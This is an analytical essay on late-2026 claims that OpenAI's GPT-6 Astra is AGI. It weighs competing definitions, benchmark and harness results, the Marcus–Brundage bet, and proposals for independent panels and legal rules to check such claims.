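People had been announcing AGI for years before 2026. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford published an essay arguing that it already existed. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that their standard was generality at any level of skill. Language models met it because they could do tasks that nobody had directly trained them to do, even if they often did them badly.

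Agüera y Arcas thinks language makes this possible. A model learns only to predict the next word, but to do that well it has to pick up a great deal about the world. He therefore calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can go on to almost anything else. Musser objects that language works differently in humans, since people who lose language through brain damage may still play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clear division between language and reasoning.

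He works for a company that sells language models, but his standard is clear, and Astra meets it easily, as did the models of 2023. Anyone who accepts this argument should conclude that AGI had arrived by 2023, about three years before Brockman and Huang said it had.

Elon Musk relied on exam scores when he claimed in a lawsuit that GPT-4 was AGI, and the claim, if true, would have helped him win. In early 2026, four academics argued in *Nature* that machines already had general intelligence, and they had no such obvious stake in the claim.

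Huang had already announced AGI in the spring of 2026, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Popularity is not evidence that agents have broad abilities. And if AGI had arrived by the spring, it could not also have arrived with Astra. Huang would profit from both announcements, because companies that believe AGI is possible on Nvidia's processors have a good reason to buy more of them.

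### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field and has its own conference and journal, responded on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so the society gathered tests that others had proposed, going back to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, and looked for public evidence of how Astra did on each.

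The list includes Nilsson's employment test, making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, METR's time horizons, the AGI levels proposed by Morris and colleagues, and ten tasks proposed by the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. The society's comparison table shows what each test evaluates and what Astra achieved on it.

Where Astra had no test result, the society used results from older models. It did this for the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to produce something its designers cannot explain. This is reasonable for the imitation game, since a newer model is unlikely to be worse at conversation. It is much less reasonable for the Lovelace test, because what designers can explain depends on how the particular system works.

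The society also collected scores on recent benchmarks, most of which OpenAI had reported itself.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working through typed commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
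| AutomationBench | Automating business processes | 41.4% |

Astra's best result is in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and its worst is on a test much like office work. But we can't rank its abilities from this table, because the tests differ in difficulty. Depending on the test, a score of 57 per cent could be far above what any person would get or well below it.

The society's method shows which tests Astra has and hasn't been given, which is useful when a developer's president has just said "we're there". Its main limit is that it can't turn scores on a dozen unrelated tests into a judgment about AGI, because researchers proposed the tests for different purposes and never agreed how many a system must pass. The society acknowledges that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

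The society also makes a small error in crediting Brockman's remark that he personally thought "we're there" to the Stratechery interview. The remark seems to come from the briefing.

### Two scores on the same games

Much of the excitement about Astra was over its scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's announcement highlighted a score of 99.9 per cent, as EconoTimes reports in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC Prize's summary, published the same day, leads with 62.7 per cent.

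Both figures are genuine. To play a game, a model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the current state of the game, prompts it for a move and passes the move back. ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that a model writes. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with it, at a cost of about $26,000. The other harness kept OpenAI's internal record of the model's reasoning from one request to the next, so Astra could continue its earlier reasoning.

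The lower score is better than it sounds. ARC-AGI-3 squares a player's efficiency, so a system that finished every level but took 26 per cent more actions than a typical successful person would score

(1/1.26)² ≈ 0.63.

Astra could also have scored 62.7 per cent by playing most levels very well and failing the rest, and the total doesn't show which happened.

ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. This must refer to the higher-scoring run, because a system that did this well on 96 per cent of levels could not score as low as 62.7. In games with five levels, where the last counts for a third of the score, it would lose about seven points at most even if it failed the remaining levels completely.

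Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, treats the gap between the two runs as a reason to distrust the 99.9 score. That goes too far, because the same model chose every move in both runs and nobody had given it the rules of the games. The second harness added only Astra's own earlier reasoning.

The standard score is still better for comparing developers because every model is tested the same way, while the higher score better shows what OpenAI's system can do when it runs as OpenAI intended. Constantin also notes that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so figures from the first day may be out of date.

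Even a perfect score would not prove AGI, as ARC Prize says. It aims to measure progress towards systems that learn new skills efficiently. A system that can't finish games that ordinary people can finish lacks some ability that people have, but finishing them would show only that it has that ability. People also learn many skills that have no levels, fixed rules or clear point of winning.

The result of the foundation's own competition is another reason for caution. Faisal reports that a team called Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest in December with 72.56 per cent, using a system that is free to download and runs offline. That is higher than Astra's score on the standard harness, yet nobody has suggested that Tufa Labs has built AGI. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the contest may have used different games from the ones Astra played.

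### Which system did what

Brockman and Huang were talking about Astra, but other systems produced some of the most striking achievements of those weeks. Within days of their statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model more capable than Astra produced the solution, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. As the AGI Society points out, this reveals a lot about what OpenAI is developing but does not show that Astra could have produced the solution itself.

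Customers also got less than the full model. Astra went first to a limited group of organisations and then to paying subscribers, and both versions block its most advanced computer security abilities. Those abilities are evidence of what the model can do, but nobody could use them for paid work through the released product.

It is easy to exaggerate how capable AI is by taking the best result from each of several systems. Suppose three systems each reach the required level in 80 fields out of 100, and that they fail in different fields at random. The chance that all three fail in a given field is

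0.2³ = 0.008,

so at least one of them succeeds in about 99 fields out of 100. A journalist who listed the best result in each field would describe something close to AGI, yet every one of the three systems would fail a fifth of the time. A company could build software that sends each job to the right system, but then it would have to know in advance which one that was.

Later models have improved on Astra, though not enough to change the assessment much. GPT-6.2 Astra does better on ARC-AGI-3 with both harnesses, but neither it nor Claude Fable 5.2 met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

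### Astra under five definitions

The table judges GPT-6 Astra by itself, using results available by early December 2026.

| Definition | Evidence in favour | What is missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic: outperforms people at most paid work | Works in ordinary software; earlier models do well on office tasks | A GDPval score; success on more than 21% of freelance projects; physical work | Not met on present evidence |
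| Cognitive profile: the ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Excellent mathematics; strong reasoning about new problems | A score on the full scale; lasting memory that does not depend on notes | Probably not met |
| Learning efficiency: learns new skills from little experience | Beats the median player's efficiency on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Evidence from skills that take weeks or years; an agreed pass mark | Strong on short games, open elsewhere |
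| Typical adult: does the cognitive tasks most people can do | Handles a wide range of desk tasks and unfamiliar games | A complete set of tests, then a long search for failures | Perhaps close, but not shown |
| Top expert: matches the best person in every field | Outstanding at mathematics | Expert results in design, music, management and many other fields | Not met |

The economic verdict would be less certain if Astra did as well as GPT-5.5 on GDPval and on all other desk work. Even then, Astra could do most of the work in the imaginary economy, measured by wages, only if we left out physical work and, probably, counted ties with professionals as wins.

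Fried describes OpenAI demonstrations in which Astra formatted a legal contract, laid out a circuit board and filled in a draft tax return. According to Hermes, OpenAI also said that Astra had taken 2 minutes 51 seconds to finish a job search that would take a person five hours. This is good evidence that Astra can attempt many kinds of work quickly, but to show that it outperforms people, someone would have to compare the results, including how suitable the jobs were and how many mistakes were in the tax return.

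We can put rough limits on Astra's missing score on the cognitive profile. GPT-5 got 57 out of 100, and Hendrycks and colleagues require the full 100 for AGI. If Astra earned full marks for reasoning about unfamiliar problems and matched GPT-5 on everything else, it would get 60. If it earned full marks for everything except storing long-term memories, and got zero there as GPT-5 did, it would get 90. The real figure is probably in between, though it could be higher if an assessor accepted notes as memory.

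Astra's case is strongest on learning efficiency, and ARC-AGI-3 isn't the only evidence. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI's staff had spent much of the year writing detailed instructions to teach their models how the company does things. He said Astra performed worse with some of these instructions than without them, because it could find better approaches for itself. Needing less preparation counts in Astra's favour on this measure. But Brockman was describing his own company's product and gave no figures, and François Chollet's formula sets no score at which a system becomes AGI.

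It is hardest to judge whether Astra meets the standard of a typical adult. Its failures on freelance projects hardly count here, since most adults could not do work such as animating a pair of earbuds either. A more relevant test would be whether Astra could run a household's affairs for a year, remember what everyone had told it and notice when something was wrong, but nobody has published one.

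Shane Legg, who proposed this standard, evidently didn't think anyone had met it, since almost three months after Astra's release he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 per cent. Legg works for a competitor, so he has no commercial reason to credit OpenAI, but his definition and earlier forecasts predate Astra.

The verdict that Astra doesn't meet the top-expert standard is the most secure of the five. The standard covers every field, so one clear failure is enough to rule a system out. Evaluators judged that Astra's work fell short of an ordinary freelancer's on almost four-fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which means it also fell short of what the best person in the field could do.

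### Pioneers and critics

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has been using Astra in his work. He told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Whether this counts against Astra being AGI depends on the definition. A machine that did everything Goertzel can do, but faster, would be valuable to an employer, and under the charter that would count in its favour. His objection is stronger if AGI must be able to solve kinds of problem that are new to it, as his own book proposed.

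Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet or use as much computing power on simple questions as today's models do. It would be more compact than humans and would have read far less, yet it would learn and reason much better. Astra is a long way from this, since OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 processors. But Bach's ideal is also well beyond any human. A system that learned as efficiently as a person would fail to meet it, so the ideal works better as a goal for research than as a threshold for AGI.

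Gary Marcus has criticised language models for years and expected to find fault with Astra. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he writes that it is, by most reports, impressive and a genuine advance. He was especially pleased by how it played ARC-AGI-3. Astra wrote compact notes about how each game worked, such as the lengths of its moving parts and which controls changed them, then used the notes to plan. Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit models of this kind.

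Marcus still rejects the claim that Astra is AGI. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks and the best performance where answers can be checked. METR's November results supported the second prediction, as newer models did much worse on tasks that a computer could not mark. Marcus has a position to defend too, but he made a specific prediction that test results could have proved wrong.

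### Why the dispute grows as AI improves

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has pointed out that a vague boundary causes more dispute as AI gets closer to it. When the best program could only play chess, someone who defined AGI as matching a typical adult and someone who defined it as matching Einstein agreed that AGI did not exist, so they had no need to settle their disagreement about the definition.

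A simple model shows how quickly this changes. Let p be the share of people whose own threshold for AGI a system has reached. If we pick two people at random, they disagree about the system when one of them accepts it and the other doesn't, and the chance of that is

2p(1 − p).

When 2 per cent of people are satisfied that a system is AGI, two people picked at random will disagree about it roughly 4 per cent of the time. At 20 per cent, they will disagree about a third of the time, and at 50 per cent, half the time, which is the maximum. Disagreement then becomes rarer, but at 95 per cent two people would still disagree almost one time in ten.

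Brockman predicted that one of three successive models would cross "most people's AGI threshold". If he is right, p, the share of people whose threshold has been crossed, is now passing 50 per cent, and disagreement over whether AGI has arrived is at its peak. If he is too optimistic and p is nearer 20 per cent, disagreement will grow with the next few models.

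## Who could check a claim of AGI, and how

Anyone who claims that AGI has arrived has to choose a definition, test a system against it and announce the result. A developer can do all three itself. It can also announce a result without stating the definition or the test, as Brockman and Huang did in September 2026.

### When the claimant controls everything

It is easy to get a false result by choosing the definition last. Suppose there are five respectable definitions of AGI, and a system that meets none of them has a 20 per cent chance of appearing to meet each one, through lucky scores or lenient marking. If the developer has to name its definition before testing, the chance of a false claim is 20 per cent. If it can try all five and announce whichever works, and the results are independent, the chance is

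1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

This doesn't require dishonesty. The developer's staff may sincerely think that the definition their system meets is the most sensible one.

Huang has shown that a claimant can choose an easy definition of AGI. According to R&D World, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, but he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia, his own company, at zero. Few people who heard only that AGI existed would have guessed that he meant something so limited.

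Whoever runs the test must make more choices, including the choice of harness, which made a large difference to Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch, when the first versions had already made the news. A developer that controls the announcement can also leave out the tests its system failed.

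An interested party's claim can still be true. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Anthropic had plenty to gain from the news, but mathematicians had agreed on what the hypothesis states long before Anthropic existed, and Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day two outside organisations, one of them responsible for Lean, said they had full confidence in the proof (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

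Alpöge had also said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody outside could check that, and Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, repeated it as fact, although he is one of the AI industry's best-known critics. The day after Marcus's post, Alpöge admitted that the number was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. He had the same interests when he made both claims, but one was right and the other was wrong, and people could tell which only where they had the means to check.

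No existing tool can check a claim of AGI the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. The nearest substitute is to have different people write the definition, run the test and announce the result, or at least to fix the definition and the test before anyone knows the result.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress, set their test three years in advance. Their bet, published on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks, and they agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

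| Level of ability | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; answer searching questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| Limit of human ability | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

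If AI can do eight of these tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. The bet favours Brundage only if AI's chance of success is above about 91 per cent.

A panel of judges that both Marcus and Brundage accept will decide, and it can consult anyone and take months. Developers can't use ten completely separate systems for the tasks, but they may adapt a system to each task with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. That rules out most of the thousand specialised programs imagined earlier. The judges will ask whether AI *could* do a task, so a task doesn't count as failed merely because no company expected to profit from it. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

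A system that could do everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would score only six out of ten. To reach eight, it must do at least two of the hardest tasks, so hardly any human could pass. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write the ten-ability definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published, but he cited the bet when he dismissed Huang's announcement as "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

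The complaint about difficulty is fair, but the one about moving the goalposts is weaker. Marcus published the ten tasks about 20 months before Astra came out, and before the ten-ability definition, so he can't have designed them to exclude Astra. But he had two published standards to choose from and chose the one that was harder to meet, which shows that sceptics, like developers, can pick a definition after the fact.

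According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus predicted at the start of 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026), he put the number solved as of 2 September at "approximately zero". This is his opinion as a party to the bet, and he gave it the day before OpenAI released Astra.

At least two of the tasks now look closer than his count suggests. Astra learned nearly all of the ARC-AGI-3 games, though these are far smaller than most video games. OpenAI says Astra turned another model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem into a form a computer could check. But the related task requires an AI system to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics without a single failure. Marcus and Brundage added this condition, and limited the papers to ones that build on existing libraries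 of computer-readable mathematics, after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original wording.

Before accepting the Riemann proof as completing the task about scientific discovery, the judges will have to decide how much human guidance is too much. The task allows "little or no human involvement", and Marcus points out that Alpöge guided the work for months.

Someone has to interpret even carefully written criteria, so the choice of judges matters as much as the criteria themselves. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster checks an earlier prediction that AI would be able to make a decent visual novel, a simple story game, from a one-paragraph description. Two AI models judged that this had probably come true, because shops were selling games advertised as almost entirely AI-made. The forecaster suspected that people had done much more for those games than write a paragraph.

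### Ng's remote-work test

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, wants judges to keep the tasks secret until the test starts. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026), he argues that developers end up tuning their models to public tests, at least indirectly. He also thinks the original Turing test rewards the wrong thing. In the Loebner Prize, a competition based on it, programs had to imitate human typing mistakes to fool the judges.

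In Ng's "Turing-AGI Test", a judge designs several days of work that someone could do remotely. The AI system, or a skilled professional for comparison, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-calling software. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

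This test covers both learning and paid work. A system that could learn an occupation from a few days' training would do well, but one that needed months of preparation for each would struggle, because nobody would know which occupation to prepare it for. The test leaves out physical work and anything that takes years to learn.

Ng published this as a proposal in January 2026 and didn't specify how many jobs a system should attempt. One is too few, because a system that could do only half of all remote jobs would have an even chance of passing if the judge picked one at random. If judges instead picked 20 jobs at random and required success at 15, that system would pass only about 2 per cent of the time, while one that could do 80 per cent of remote jobs would pass about 80 per cent of the time. This would require 20 judges' worth of work and 20 skilled people for comparison, which is expensive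 but costs far less than training a leading model.

Ng would welcome a competition in which every system failed, because it would deflate exaggerated claims and make an investment bubble less likely. He also thinks a company whose system passed would have built something extremely valuable.

### Votes and verifying panels

Some definitions are too broad for any practical test, so experts have to judge whether a system meets them. The forecasting panel LEAP, for example, would settle its AGI question by majority vote. Voting can improve on individual judgment. If 11 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. But a vote adds no evidence, so if all the voters rely on the same misleading benchmark score, they will probably all make the same mistake.

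A panel with the power to investigate could do a better job of checking a claim of AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to use one in 2025, but disclosed too little about it for outsiders to judge whether to trust its decisions.

Panel members should own no shares in the developer or its competitors, and should declare any consulting work. Neither side should choose them alone. Marcus and Brundage solve this well by using a judge they both accept. One is a prominent sceptic and the other a former OpenAI employee, so such a judge is unlikely to favour either. The panel also needs people who know the work in question, because computer scientists are poorly placed to judge whether a system does a midwife's or tax inspector's job well.

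The panel would need access to the system itself, including the version customers use and any stronger version the claim relies on. It should be able to set its own tasks, choose the harness and see the developer's records of how much it prepared the system for each kind of work.

Before testing, the panel should publish a written definition that states which tasks count, how it will weight them, which humans the system has to match and how much the system may cost to run. After testing, it should publish its verdict with its reasons, including any dissent. The verdict could be "yes", "no" or "not shown", because a lack of evidence that a system has an ability doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. For Astra, "not shown" would have been the right verdict under several definitions.

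Finally, the panel needs a way to revise its decisions. A decision about one version of a model may not apply to the next, and someone may discover that the test questions were in the training data. The panel should date each decision, keep the original results beside any corrections and let outsiders request a review. Outsiders should also be able to request the first assessment, so that a developer can't avoid one by not claiming AGI, as OpenAI could have done under the Microsoft agreement.

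### Scoring the definitions themselves

A panel also has to decide whether its definition is good enough to use. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by Aguilera Briones, a researcher in business administration at a Mexican university, sets out a procedure for this called the DAF-AGI framework. The framework scores each definition low, partial or high on five criteria, according to how well people with different interests could use the definition to reach a public verdict. It doesn't determine whether any system is AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter scores "partial" on all five criteria.

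| Criterion | Question | Problem with the charter |
|---|---|---|
| Can be tested | Could competent people run a test and agree on the result? | It is unclear whether AI must only be able to do the work, or must actually replace workers |
| Generality | Does it require breadth across fields chosen in advance? | Whoever applies it can choose the occupations |
| Autonomy | Is it clear how independently the system must act? | "Highly autonomous" has no condition that anyone could verify |
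| Comparison | Is it clear whom or what the system must match? | It leaves open the workers' skill, the cost and the quality |
| Stability | Would the same rule give comparable results over time? | Nothing fixes how the list of occupations would change |

The definitions based on ten mental abilities and on learning efficiency do best, each with three "high" scores and two "partial" ones. The lowest-scoring definition, that AGI means outperforming humans at most cognitive tasks, is a composite Aguilera Briones built from common statements. It scores "low" on every criterion except whether it can be tested, largely because a claimant can choose both the tasks and the humans.

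The framework then adds an unscored audit. It records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the decision, and who may revise the definition. OpenAI wrote the charter and can gain from declaring AGI or from delaying the declaration. No one is assigned to certify the result, there is no outside appeal, and only OpenAI can revise the text. Aguilera Briones adds that a writer's interest in the verdict doesn't make the definition wrong or prove that the writer acted strategically.

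Keeping the audit separate is the framework's best idea. A definition can be precise even when a company that profits from it controls it, and a single combined score would hide that control.

The scores are less reliable. Aguilera Briones selected the definitions, wrote the scoring rules and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that this doesn't validate the framework. No test has shown whether independent scorers would agree. They might well disagree about the charter's stability. Under the published rules, a definition scores "low" if someone can change its tasks or its method of adding them up after seeing the results. A developer applying the charter could count either hours or wages, depending on which gave the result it preferred, so the charter's stability seems closer to "low" than "partial". But the rules and the reasons for each score are public, so anyone who disagrees with a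 score can identify the exact step they dispute.

Aguilera Briones also worries about countries that have no part in writing these definitions. The 19 Latin American countries in one regional index produce about 6.6 per cent of the world's output but receive 1.12 per cent of its AI investment. Their governments could end up regulating or buying AI according to thresholds that foreign companies wrote and can change. Aguilera Briones argues that a country needn't write its own definition of AGI, but should have enough expertise to check how an imported one works, dispute it and refuse a revision. Developing that expertise is much cheaper than building a leading model.

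### Objections to outside checks

Developers can train for a test that is fixed in advance, and a high score may then show little about what else the system can do. Secret tasks and new material reduce this problem. The bet requires films and novels that the system hasn't seen. OpenAI says it built a new test from software flaws found between June and August 2026, because it worried that Astra might have learned about older ones in training. Outsiders can't examine secret questions, but judges can publish them afterwards and write new ones for the next system. Training for a test also matters less when the test is very broad, because a developer that trained its system to do any remote job a judge might think of would have built what Ng was looking for.

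Experts described as independent may still have a stake in the verdict. Many people who understand leading AI systems have worked for their developers, own shares in them or hope for research funding from them. Others have spent years predicting that the technology would fail. A few such members can make a panel's vote much less reliable. Suppose 4 of the panel's 11 members would vote "yes" whatever the evidence, and the other 7 each have a 60 per cent chance of being right. If the system is not AGI, a majority will vote "no" only about 16 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if all 11 members had a 60 per cent chance of being right.

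Excluding everyone with an opinion would leave nobody qualified, so Aguilera Briones's audit sensibly treats financial interests separately from reputations and intellectual commitments. A panel can balance people who have argued for opposite conclusions, but it's harder to offset the bias of someone who will make millions from a "yes". Requiring eight votes out of 11 would also help, though it would make a correct "yes" harder to reach.

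The deepest objection to a panel is that it can't settle a dispute about what a word means. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as "art". People who understand such a term still disagree about when it applies because using it involves a value judgment, so more test results wouldn't end the disagreement.

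Aguilera Briones illustrates this with a hypothetical claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Someone who counts tasks may accept the claim, while someone who requires that adult's whole range of mental abilities will reject it, because the systems tested in 2025 could not store long-term memories. They can disagree even though both compare AI with a well-educated adult and agree on every score.

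A panel can establish that a system meets one definition of AGI and fails another, even though it can't settle what AGI really means. That is most of what an investor or a government needs to know. If a developer publishes its definition and its evidence, people who reject the definition can still check whether the system meets it, then test the same system against their own. For example, whether a system outperforms professionals at 60 per cent of 2025's paid work, measured by wages, doesn't depend on how anyone defines AGI.

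### Attaching duties to capabilities

Governments and companies can often avoid the term "AGI" by deciding what must happen when a system can do something specific. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both have policies that call for stronger safeguards when a system reaches set levels of dangerous ability.

In a recent example, OpenAI could restrict Astra's hacking abilities in the released versions without anyone having to decide whether the model was AGI. OpenAI had its own staff and outside experts test Astra with its safeguards switched off. On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100 per cent, compared with 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, a similar test, Astra scored 42.4 per cent and Sol 30.3 per cent.

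A threshold for action can also be more cautious than a definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that a rule meant to prevent harm can reasonably tolerate false alarms, while a public verdict that AGI exists should not. Failing to restrict a dangerous model could do far more harm than restricting one that turns out to be harmless, which costs some sales.

But capability thresholds do not by themselves settle who has the power to define, test and announce. Aguilera Briones's audit found that OpenAI's leaders make the final decisions under its policy, with advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic also certifies its own results, although it publishes risk reports and a record of changes to its policy, and says it aims to have outside reviews. The public has no formal role under either company's policy. Thresholds for specific dangers can also miss the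 effects of broad ability. A system that was quite good at thousands of office jobs might put many people out of work without crossing a threshold for hacking or biological weapons, so a government worried about employment would still need to measure how much paid work AI can do.

### Legal definitions and misleading claims

Two of the best-known AI laws work without a definition of AGI. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "general-purpose" AI models, which must competently do a wide range of tasks, a much lower standard than AGI. It sets extra requirements for models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The amount of computation is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to ability,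 since developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount.

The European law also divides the decision between several parties. Legislators wrote the test, and a developer must notify the European Commission when its model meets it. The Commission can classify a model on its own or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, and the developer can later ask it to reconsider. A law about AGI could divide the decision the same way, though it would need a better measure than a count of operations.

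Rules against misleading statements could apply to some claims of AGI even if no law defined the term. American securities law prohibits companies from misleading investors about important facts, but it treats opinions more leniently. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about documents for a share offering, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still be misleading if the company leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. Brockman's remark that he personally thought "we're there" would therefore be hard to challenge unless he didn't believe it or was hiding results that undermined it. It would be much riskier for OpenAI to state in a share prospectus that Astra outperforms people at most paid work.

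Regulators have already used consumer law to challenge a narrower claim that AI can match human professionals. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. Regulators could also ask for evidence from a developer that sold an AI product as equal to professionals in every field.

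These rules unintentionally favor vague claims. Regulators and investors can more easily disprove a claim of AGI if the company has defined the term precisely and published its results than if it has only announced "the AGI era." A securities regulator could reduce that advantage by requiring any company that uses the term when selling shares to state its definition, the tests it ran and who checked the results.
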